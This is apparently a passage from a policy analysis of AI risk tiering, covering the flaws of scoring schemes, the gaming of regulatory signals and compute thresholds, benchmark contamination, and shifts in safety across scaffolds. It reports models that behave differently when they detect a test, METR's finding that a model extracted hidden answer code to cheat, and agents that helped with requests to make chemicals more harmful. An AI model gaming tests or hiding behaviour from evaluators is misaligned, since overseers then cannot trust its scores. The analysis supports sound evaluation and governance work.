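The curve in the first layer makes the scheme least able to distinguish between the worst failures, although Muhammad and colleagues intend it to make frequent, severe failures stand out. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 increases U by 0.45, while raising it from 20 to 25 increases U by only 0.04.

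The governance rating is higher for uses that the law regulates strictly, which makes sense because those uses tend to have higher stakes. But it is also higher for a company whose management system has passed outside audits, so a company that improved its governance from documented to audited could raise its own risk score.

The effect of the residual-risk rating also contradicts the formula. Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering this rating from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03 in many simulation runs. The formula gives the rating a weight of 0.15, so this change should have lowered the score by 0.0075.

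### Ratings that only give an order

Most schemes that add or multiply ratings have a deeper problem, because a rating from 1 to 5 is usually ordinal, meaning it ranks cases without showing how far apart they are. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The likelihood ratings in *CORTEX*, for example, don't always reflect the size of the difference between incident counts. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, has 42 incidents and receives a 5. Toxic or misleading output also receives a 5, although it has 66 incidents, 24 more than prompt injection. Leaks of personal data have 35 incidents, only seven fewer than prompt injection, but receive a 4.

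Multiplying ratings of likelihood and impact can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose agent A scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and agent B scores 3 for both. Their products are 10 and 9, so A appears riskier. But suppose a likelihood of 2 means a 1% chance per year and 3 means 10%, while an impact of 3 means a loss of $100,000 and 5 means $500,000. Then A's expected loss is $5,000 a year and B's is $10,000. Adding the ratings gives the same wrong order, 7 to 6.

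A risk matrix is a table that turns a rating for frequency and a rating for severity into a priority. A mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Judging severity also requires interpretation, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

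A risk matrix can do worse than chance if frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. For example, a matrix might rate a probability above 50% as "high" and a loss above $500,000 as "high". A risk with two high ratings goes in the top tier, a risk with one goes in the medium tier, and a risk with none goes in the low tier.

| | Chance per year | Loss | Tier | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
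| Agent C | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| Agent D | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Agent E | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

Agent D has more than twice the expected loss of the others but is in the lowest tier. On the line between C and E, where the loss falls by $100,000 for each extra 10 percentage points of chance, every agent in the low tier has a larger expected loss than every agent in the medium tier.

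Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that this pattern is quite common. It is probably common among AI agents too, because a sensible company gives its closest supervision to the agents that could do the most damage, which makes their failures rarer.

Cox concludes that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. A regulator can avoid some of the errors by estimating chances and losses directly, even roughly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes this approach with RISKEE, a tool that maps the possible steps in an attack and calculates the risk from numerical estimates. These estimates can still be wrong, but their product has a clear meaning. The ARC rubric avoids adding ordinal ratings because a single top score decides the tier.

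### When the weights decide the tier

A composite score also depends on its weights. Muhammad and colleagues let organisations choose their own, and two reasonable choices can reverse a ranking.

False statements by a public chat assistant have a higher core rating (0.763) than missing audit trails in a diagnostic assistant for hospitals (0.302), because false statements are more common in the incident database. The hospital system has higher ratings for all the other components, at 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80 in the order of the table. These are the default ratings from *CORTEX*.

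| | Default weights | Core 0.25, all others 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, chat assistant | 0.705 (High) | 0.693 (Moderate) |
| Missing audit trails, hospital assistant | 0.668 (Moderate) | 0.721 (High) |

The alternative gives slightly less weight to past incidents and weights the other five components equally. The two systems swap tiers as a result, even though neither has changed. If a company owned both and could fix only one problem this year, which one it fixed would depend on the weights.

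If one system rates higher than another on every component, it can't rank lower under any set of positive weights. Other rankings can depend on the weights, so a regulator could recalculate each tier with several reasonable sets and send the systems that change tier to an inspector, since the score alone isn't enough to place them.

Another answer is to keep the ratings separate. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a set of automatic security checks for language models, and they consider a single score too coarse for many purposes. They suggest several profiles that would weight the checks for different purposes, but leave the choice of weights to future work. They had earlier tried a detailed list of each model's components at their own laboratory, and concluded that such a list does not show how the components interact to create a weakness.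 A weighted sum has the same limitation, because it adds each rating separately and ignores combinations that are worse than the sum of their parts.

### What incident databases can show

The signals' weights would be less arbitrary if someone had fitted them to actual harm. The obvious source of data on harm is the AI Incident Database, but its contents depend heavily on who selects and classifies the reports.

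Muhammad and colleagues report sorting more than 1,200 incidents by hand into the 29 kinds of failure, but the counts in their table add up to only 624, and they don't explain the difference. The likelihood ratings depend on these counts, so the missing incidents could change the order of the ratings.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records from the same database. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to how companies govern deployed systems, and removed those involving scams, impersonation, misinformation, other malicious use or copyright disputes. That left 480 incidents. Software then searched the reports for words that suggested monitoring, notification, investigation or withdrawal of the system.

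In 77.1% of the incidents, no public evidence was found of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. This is not the share of companies that broke the law, because many of the incidents happened before the Act was adopted in 2024, and a news story may not mention a company's monitoring even if it exists.

Companies had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of incidents that outsiders found. This comparison is partly circular, because the way an incident came to light was itself one of the indicators of compliance. An incident that a company's monitor had found would almost automatically count as evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that many problems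 companies find and fix never reach the database.

These studies are useful for learning how systems fail. Someone who designs a test or a checklist can read hundreds of real cases and add the failures that nobody had expected. The counts alone are a poor guide to which systems are most dangerous, because

reported incidents = systems in use × harms per system × share of harms reported

Suppose a database contains 40 incidents involving customer-service agents and 10 involving medical agents. If 100,000 customer-service agents and 1,000 medical agents are in use, the medical agents have 25 times as many reported incidents per system. If the press also reports half of the harms from customer service but only a tenth of those from medicine, the true rate for medical agents is 125 times as high. A likelihood rating based on the raw counts would wrongly rank customer-service agents as more likely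 to cause harm.

Nobody has reliable figures for either missing term. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says there is very minimal evidence about the uses of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. The US federal inventory does count AI uses, though imperfectly. If agencies also had to report every harm from a listed use, researchers could calculate rates for at least one group of systems.

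### Checking tiers against later harm

A tiering scheme predicts that systems in the top tier will cause more harm than the others. The evidence for *CORTEX* consists of scores and simulations, and does not test this prediction because it doesn't compare a system's tier with what the system did afterwards. The incidents behind its likelihood ratings would not be a fair test either, since the scheme has already used them. A fairer test would be to set the ratings using incidents up to 2023 and check whether those ratings predicted harm from 2024 onwards.

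Some of the checks in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* have been tested on planted faults, which shows whether they detect a known problem but not how often that problem leads to harm. Nathanson and colleagues planted faults in a 20-billion-parameter open model, including a file in an unsafe format and another with a single altered byte, and their software blocked both. They also measured how well other checks separate clean inputs from contaminated ones, including the share of contaminated inputs caught when 5% of clean ones cause a false alarm. Dividing that share by the false alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio, so a check that caught 80% at that setting would have a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16.

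Researchers could test signals against real harm without counting every system. They could take 200 systems that caused serious harm and 1,000 chosen at random from a register of those that did not, then look up what each signal showed before the harm occurred. If a signal flagged 180 of the harmful systems and 100 of the others, its likelihood ratio would be 9. Doctors use the same design, called a case-control study, to investigate rare diseases.

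Such a study could also show whether one general score is enough. The researchers would record the general score and a cyber test result for the same systems, then look only at the systems the general score flagged. If the cyber test flagged a much larger share of the harmful systems than of the others, it would add information. If it flagged about the same share of both, regulators could save the money spent on it.

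The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends mostly on the number of harmful systems in the study. A signal that caught 18 of 20 could have a true sensitivity from about 70% to 97%. If it caught 180 of 200, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. The study would also need to include harms that companies found themselves. Otherwise, a signal such as reach might look good only because journalists pay more attention to popular products.

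Safeguards can make a signal look less sensitive than it is. Suppose a signal correctly flags 18 of 20 dangerous agents, and the duties of the top tier prevent 17 of those 18 from doing harm. Only three agents then cause harm, and the signal flagged just one of them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 33% instead of 90%. To avoid this, a regulator could record the signals for a trial period before the tiers carry any duties.

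For catastrophic harm, nobody can wait for 200 cases or run a trial without safeguards. Researchers would have to use the findings of full inspections instead. They would inspect a random sample of agents from every tier, without telling the inspectors which tier an agent was in. If inspectors knew an agent was in the top tier, they might search it harder and find more, which would make the signal appear better than it is.

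## How signals are gamed, and what makes them harder to game

A signal that sorts systems well may sort them badly once a rule relies on it, because the rule gives companies a reason to change the signal. Suppose researchers find that a safety test has a likelihood ratio of 9 among companies that gain nothing from a better score. Once the score determines a company's duties, some companies will work on raising the score instead of improving safety.

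### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, only one of which involves someone working against the regulator.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a regulator who picks the systems with the best scores also tends to pick those whose scores were lucky. Suppose a system's safety score is its true safety plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A system that scores 20 points above average is then expected to be only 10 points safer than average.

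How badly a score misleads depends on how large its errors can be. If the errors follow a bell curve, higher scores still go with better outcomes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the top scorers. A regulator who sees a perfect safety score should therefore check that the test ran properly.

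In the extremal variant, a relationship holds over the usual range and fails beyond it. For example, a company might find that agents cause fewer losses when an officer approves 20 of their actions a day, and then require approval for all 300. The officer starts approving actions without reading them, so the approvals no longer prevent losses.

The causal variant occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between a signal and risk. Agents with detailed logs may be safer because careful companies tend to keep logs. If a regulator makes logs compulsory, careless companies will keep them too, and the regulator will no longer be able to use logs to tell which companies are careful.

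In the adversarial variant, people whose goals differ from the measurer's change their behavior in response to the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a regulator who lowered an agent's risk tier after a year without reported incidents would give companies a reason not to report incidents.

### When gaming pays

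In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) treat gaming as a game between two players. One publishes a rule for sorting people, and the other sees the rule and decides whether to change the traits it uses. In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, so parents fill an attic with unread books before applying. The second player makes a change only if the better result is worth more than the money and effort the change takes.

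Suppose a regulator scores agents for risk from 0 to 100 and wants every agent with a true score of 70 or more in the top tier. That tier's duties cost a company $200,000. A company can lower its agent's score, without making the agent safer, for $20,000 a point. If the cut-off is 70, companies whose agents score between 70 and 80 will pay to get below it.

The regulator could anticipate this and set the cut-off at 60. For an agent with a true score of 70 or more, getting below 60 would cost more than $200,000, so its company would accept the top tier. Agents with true scores below 70 would end up in the lower tier, as the regulator intended. But companies whose agents score between 60 and 70 would have to spend up to $200,000 each to reach the tier they already belonged in. The regulator also needs to know what gaming costs. If a company finds a way to lower scores for $10,000 a point, dangerous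 agents will reach the lower tier again.

Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one, but that the problem is intractable for costs in general. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

Companies can also change a signal by reducing the risk. The owner of an invoice agent can remove its bank access, which lowers both its permissions score and the damage it can do. The owner could instead keep the access and describe the agent as a calculator. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) calls the first change improvement and the second gaming. It cites a finding that a rule can encourage improvement only if some improvement costs less than every way of gaming.

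Inspection can change which of the two is cheaper. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add it to the model by treating the risk of getting caught as part of the price of faking:

price of faking = cost of the fake + probability of detection × (gain lost + penalty)

In their example, an applicant values acceptance at 1 and would pay a penalty of 1 if caught faking, so being caught means losing 2. Inflating a statement of assets costs 0.2, while honestly earning a credential costs 0.6. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20%, where both options cost 0.6.

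A signal that companies could easily fake can still be useful to a regulator if someone checks it often enough.

### Staying under a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable than expected from its counted training compute, and proposes a remedy for each.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
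|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of an existing model | Not estimated | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse, where a new model learns from an existing one | Up to about 10 times | Lower the threshold tenfold for such models, or cover every model whose "teacher" is above the threshold |
| Expansion, where a developer adds untrained parts to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Lower the EU threshold for such models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or even 2 × 10²⁴ |
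| More computing for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer | Convert the extra computing into training compute and add it to the total |

All four techniques have ordinary uses, and developers mostly adopt them to save money or improve their products, so a low compute figure is not evidence of evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos show what the law would allow, but they don't document any developer using these techniques to avoid a duty.

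The 15% rule comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Cutting the loss by 2%, assumed to be the smallest clearly detectable improvement, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. The rule was proposed for the since-revoked Executive Order 14110, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted.

The rule would also create a small loophole. A developer who used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 14% more for fine-tuning would use about 1.03 × 10²⁶ in total but stay below a 10²⁶ threshold, because the fine-tuning would not count. California's law avoids this by counting all fine-tuning.

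Reuse is harder to handle because the tenfold saving is an upper estimate. In one set of experiments, the best reused models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore capture many models that had gained much less from reuse.

A rule that covers every model with a teacher above the threshold avoids having to estimate the saving. But a developer may never release the teacher, and the regulator might then not know it exists. The rule could also be harsh on small developers. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model made by a team of six, learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If either was above the threshold, Orca's team would have the same duties as the developer of a model many times its size.

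*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU AI Act nor the revoked order imposed any duty based on the computing a model uses to answer. Cost partly limits how far developers can exploit this gap, because each answer becomes 100 to 1,000 times more expensive. That expense would make little sense for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could be worthwhile for a few very valuable tasks.

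A dishonest developer may not need any of these techniques. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and reporting a false figure is far easier than redesigning a training run.

### Models that have seen the test

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026, gives a model a bug from an open-source project and runs tests on its fix. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in a model's training data.

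OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information from the release notes that introduced it.

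The audit is strong evidence of exposure but little evidence of intent, since developers train on public code for good reasons. OpenAI also did not measure how many points the exposure added to each model's score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company withdrew its recommendation after a second audit in July found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct repairs, while others accepted incomplete ones. These faults could make a score wrong even if no developer or model cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions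 from the projects' histories.

A model that has seen the answers to a capability test scores higher on it, which would push the model into a higher tier. A company that wants a lower tier would rather its model did badly on capability tests and well on safety tests. Commercial interest discourages companies from deliberately failing general benchmarks, because a low coding score, for example, would lose them customers. Few customers choose a product by its score on a test of weapons knowledge, so commercial pressure does little to prevent deliberate failure on those tests.

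### Models that behave differently when tested

A model can distort a test even if its developer wants an honest result, because it may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, people scored 0.819, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved detection more than increasing model size did.

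Much of the models' ability to tell tests from real requests came from recognizing the format. When the researchers mixed the formats, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. One model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly chance.

In one test, 35 models received 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%. If a regulator set the limit for a lower risk tier at 15%, the average model would miss that tier on the plain requests but qualify for it when the prompt mentioned a grader.

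Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results overstate how safe models are in use. Their averages only partly support this, because telling the models the situation was real lowered compliance further, to 12.2%. The models may have become more cautious whenever a prompt stressed that the answer mattered. The averages also hide large differences, since calling a request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

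Models may also recognise a test without showing it in their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of six open models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity. But a model that can tell the difference does not necessarily act on it. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) advises evaluators to report how models describe the test to themselves, because different descriptions are associated with different behaviour. A regulator therefore could not correct a safety score by subtracting a single measure of awareness.

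Some models cheat openly on tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy the task forbade. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

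| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a top tier began at 50 hours, the model's tier would depend entirely on how cheating attempts were counted. None of the three methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

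Punishing the cheating could make matters worse by teaching a model to hide it. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces that pressure, and warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved less visibly. (OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that used its confidential information, though METR says the company's review changed none of them.)

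### What each signal costs to fake

The signals differ in who reports them, how much it costs to change them without reducing risk, and who could notice.

| Signal | Who reports it | Cost of faking it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | Low for a false figure, high for redesigned training | Cloud companies with billing records |
| Reach | Company that hosts the model | Low, by counting users differently | Auditor with server logs |
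| Score on a public test | Developer or outside tester | Low, by training on the answers | Anyone can rerun the test, but only someone with the training data can rule out exposure |
| Score on a hidden test | Outside tester | Higher, because the company must obtain the questions or the model must recognise the test | The tester |
| Declared use | Provider | Almost nothing, by rewording a description | Someone who watches the system in use |
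| Permissions | Firm that uses the system | Low on paper, high if software enforces them | Banks and other services the agent connects to |
| Human approval | Firm that uses the system | Low, by approving without reading | Inspector who samples the approvals |
| Harm rate | Firm that uses the system | Low, by not looking for harm | Customers and others who suffer it |

Enforced permissions are probably the hardest signal to game. If the bank's own records show that an agent can't make payments, the company has either removed the danger or persuaded the bank to lie. Declared use is the easiest to game, since one false sentence can change the tier.

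The harm rate measures risk most directly, but it also rewards companies for overlooking harm. If the regulator counts incidents, a company that checks 1,000 sessions and finds 10 harmful ones looks worse than one that checks 100 and finds one, even though their harm rates are the same. Dividing by the number of sessions checked corrects this, but a company can still choose which sessions to check.

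### Hidden tests and unannounced audits

Keeping test prompts hidden prevents a company from training its model on them. AILuminate has both hidden and published prompts, so evaluators can also compare a system's results on the two sets. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 1% of the 12,000 published prompts and 2% of the 12,000 hidden ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. If other systems each do about equally well on both sets, the developer has probably tuned its system to the published prompts.

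Secrecy does not last, however, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results, as Hardt and colleagues point out. If the tester sends questions to a model on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them, so the tester needs a supply of new questions. Regulators also owe companies an explanation of the rules they must follow, but they can publish the subject of a test, the scoring method and the threshold, and keep only the questions secret.

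The timing of an audit can also be kept secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who checks some of them. If the company knows the schedule, it can report honestly in the audited rounds and add five percentage points in the others, so the auditor never sees a false report.

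If the audit schedule is random and private, a company can't report honestly only in the rounds it knows will be audited. Suppose the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds at random to audit, and the company reports falsely in eight. The company avoids detection only if the auditor picks the four honest rounds, a chance of 1 in 495. A single false report has a one-third chance of being in an audited round.

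A company can also escape by reporting on too few cases. Burnat and Davidson's auditor allows for sampling error and, with no extra tolerance, accepts a gap of up to

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

where r is the reported rate and n the number of cases behind it. Suppose a company reports that it corrects 45% of its agent's errors within a day, when the truth is 40%. With 1,000 cases, the allowed gap is 3.1 percentage points, and the auditor catches the false report. With 100 cases it is 9.8 points, and the report passes.

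Burnat and Davidson therefore test a 500-case minimum, which cuts the allowed gap to 4.4 points in this example. They also test a policy that audits every later round after one suspicious result. That policy fails against a company that knows the basic schedule and is honest on the scheduled audit dates, because it never produces the suspicious result that would trigger the extra audits.

Cross-checks compare what a company reports with a record that somebody else keeps. A regulator can compare reported training compute with a cloud company's bills, or an agent's stated permissions with a bank's access logs. Two independent checks that each have a 20% chance of exposing a false report have a 36% chance together (1 − 0.8²). The gain is much smaller if both records come from the same company, which can alter them to match.

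### Random inspection and penalties

Random inspection can deter gaming even if most companies never meet an inspector. A company that cares only about money will not game a signal if

share inspected × chance of detection × penalty > gain from gaming

Suppose a lower tier saves a company $1 million, a regulator inspects 5% of systems at random, and inspectors detect gaming in half of the gamed systems they examine. The chance of getting caught is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, so the penalty must exceed $1 million ÷ 0.025 = $40 million to deter gaming. If the company also loses the $1 million when caught, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the threshold falls to $39 million.

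The table shows the alternatives for the register of 1,000 agents, if each inspection costs $100,000.

| Share inspected | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $40 million | $5 million |
| 5% | 90% | $22 million | $5 million |
| 20% | 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 20% | 90% | $5.6 million | $20 million |

A company's assets limit how much a fine can deter it, so high penalties aren't always the cheap solution they appear to be. A company with $5 million in assets can't pay $40 million. To deter it with fines alone, the regulator would need at least a 20% chance of catching it. At a 50% detection rate, that means inspecting 40% of systems. Suspending the product may be a better threat to a small company.

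Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 2% of the honest companies they inspect, 50 such inspections a year will produce about one false accusation, and a $40 million fine could destroy an innocent firm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an enforcer who doesn't bear this harm will prefer severe penalties and little detection, while one who weighs everyone's welfare will prefer mild penalties and more detection. They also find that checking more than is needed to deter gaming isn't worthwhile, because it mostly adds false accusations.

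*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends better detection as well as better targeting. In its example, an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit (0.8 × 8 ÷ 20) and a 69% chance over three annual audits (1 − 0.68³). Automated checks can raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost.

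The obvious systems to inspect are those just below a tier threshold, because their owners gain the most from a small change in the signal. If the regulator used 40 of its 50 inspections on the 100 agents closest to the threshold, each would have a 40% chance of inspection, and a penalty just above $5 million would deter their owners. The other ten inspections should stay random, or companies would learn to aim well below the threshold.

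These calculations assume that the regulator keeps inspecting even when it finds little. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" that arises when it doesn't. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $100,000, finding a gamed system is worth $1 million to it, and inspectors detect half of the gamed systems they examine. Inspecting is worth the cost only if more than 20% of companies are gaming, because at 20% the expected benefit of an inspection is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000. If a higher penalty deters gaming, the regulator cuts back its inspections until gaming is profitable again. The share of companies that game therefore settles at about 20% whatever the penalty. A law that fixes the number of random inspections would avoid this, and cheaper inspections would lower the share at which it settles.

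### Measuring how common gaming is

Nobody knows how many companies game the signals that decide their tiers. Burnat and Davidson chose their simulated companies to test audit rules, and say that the simulation doesn't estimate how often real companies game their signals. METR's result concerns one model. OpenAI's audits cover two benchmarks, and no law uses either to assign a tier.

One sign of gaming would be an unusual number of models just below a threshold. Suppose that before a rule takes effect, ten models a year fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP and ten just above, and that afterwards 16 fall just below and four just above. If a model were still equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 16 or more of the 20 falling below would be less than 1%. But many developers don't publish their compute, and a false report would count a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

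Randomly inspecting low-tier systems would give a better estimate of how many have falsified signals. If inspectors examined 200 and found six, the observed rate would be 3%, but if they noticed only half the cases, the true rate would be about 6%. To learn how many they notice, a regulator could ask a few companies to submit falsified records without telling the inspectors which records were false. To check for evaluation awareness, researchers could compare a model's rate of harmful answers in tests with its rate in a hand-checked sample of real conversations.

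Inspectors would also need to record why a system's tier changed. If 30 agents moved to a lower tier after a rule took effect, and 25 of them had lost access to a bank account, the rule would have made most of those agents safer. If 25 had only changed their descriptions, 25 dangerous agents would be in the wrong tier.

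## Whether a tier holds in a different deployment

A tier can be wrong even if nobody games the signals, because testers measure an agent in one setting and it then runs in another, with different tools, users and possible losses. A help-desk agent might belong in a low tier at a software company but not in a hospital, where the people asking for help are patients.

### Three ways a tier can fail to carry over

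A flag multiplies the odds that an agent is dangerous by the signal's likelihood ratio. A new deployment can change this calculation in three ways. The signal's value can change, so an agent that exceeded the threshold in one scaffold may stay below it in another. The link between signal and harm can change, which alters the likelihood ratio. The base rate can change, which alters the odds before the flag.

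A regulator can correct a signal's measured value by repeating the test in the new setting. The regulator needs data on harm from that setting to correct the likelihood ratio, and needs to inspect a random sample to find the new base rate.

### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an agent must work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for the same model on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with a standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

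The two figures come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in the second. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. If a top tier began at 80%, Astra would reach it only in the second scaffold, whatever the reasoning setting.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an effect in GPT-5.6 Sol similar to Astra's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which TNW had also published, to scores from different scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gap.

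ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard-scaffold score is fairer for comparing models from different companies. A regulator who wants an upper limit on what a model can do should use the higher score, since customers can use the provider's features too.

The scaffold can also change safety scores, though often by less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a task into pieces, sends each piece to the model in a separate call and combines the results.

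A likely cause is that splitting a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options, so the model had to answer an open question. In a separate experiment, changing the question format moved most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Part of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from the measurement.

The average also combines changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for this scaffold by adjusting every model's score by the same amount. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

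### One model as a chatbot and as an agent

Gringras tested answers to questions, but agents can also search databases and take actions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared four GPT models on their own with the same models inside five agents built for scientific work. The researchers tested them with 50 requests for help making a chemical more harmful. They made each request three times and counted it if at least one answer gave real help.

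GPT-5.2 helped with 2% of the requests on its own, 20% inside the agent ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. Inside a fourth agent, STELLA, it still helped with only 2%. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, was no more likely to help with direct requests inside any of the five agents than on its own.

GPT-6-Luna did worse against an adaptive attack, which rewrites a request based on the model's earlier replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% when the model ran inside the agents. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

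Lee and colleagues don't yet know which part of an agent causes the change. Each of the 50 requests accounts for 2%, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would work. None of these limitations could plausibly explain a rise from one request to 36.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports a similar drop in refusals when only the format changed. The same model refused 58% of harmful requests in a chatbot format and 3% of the same requests in an agent format.

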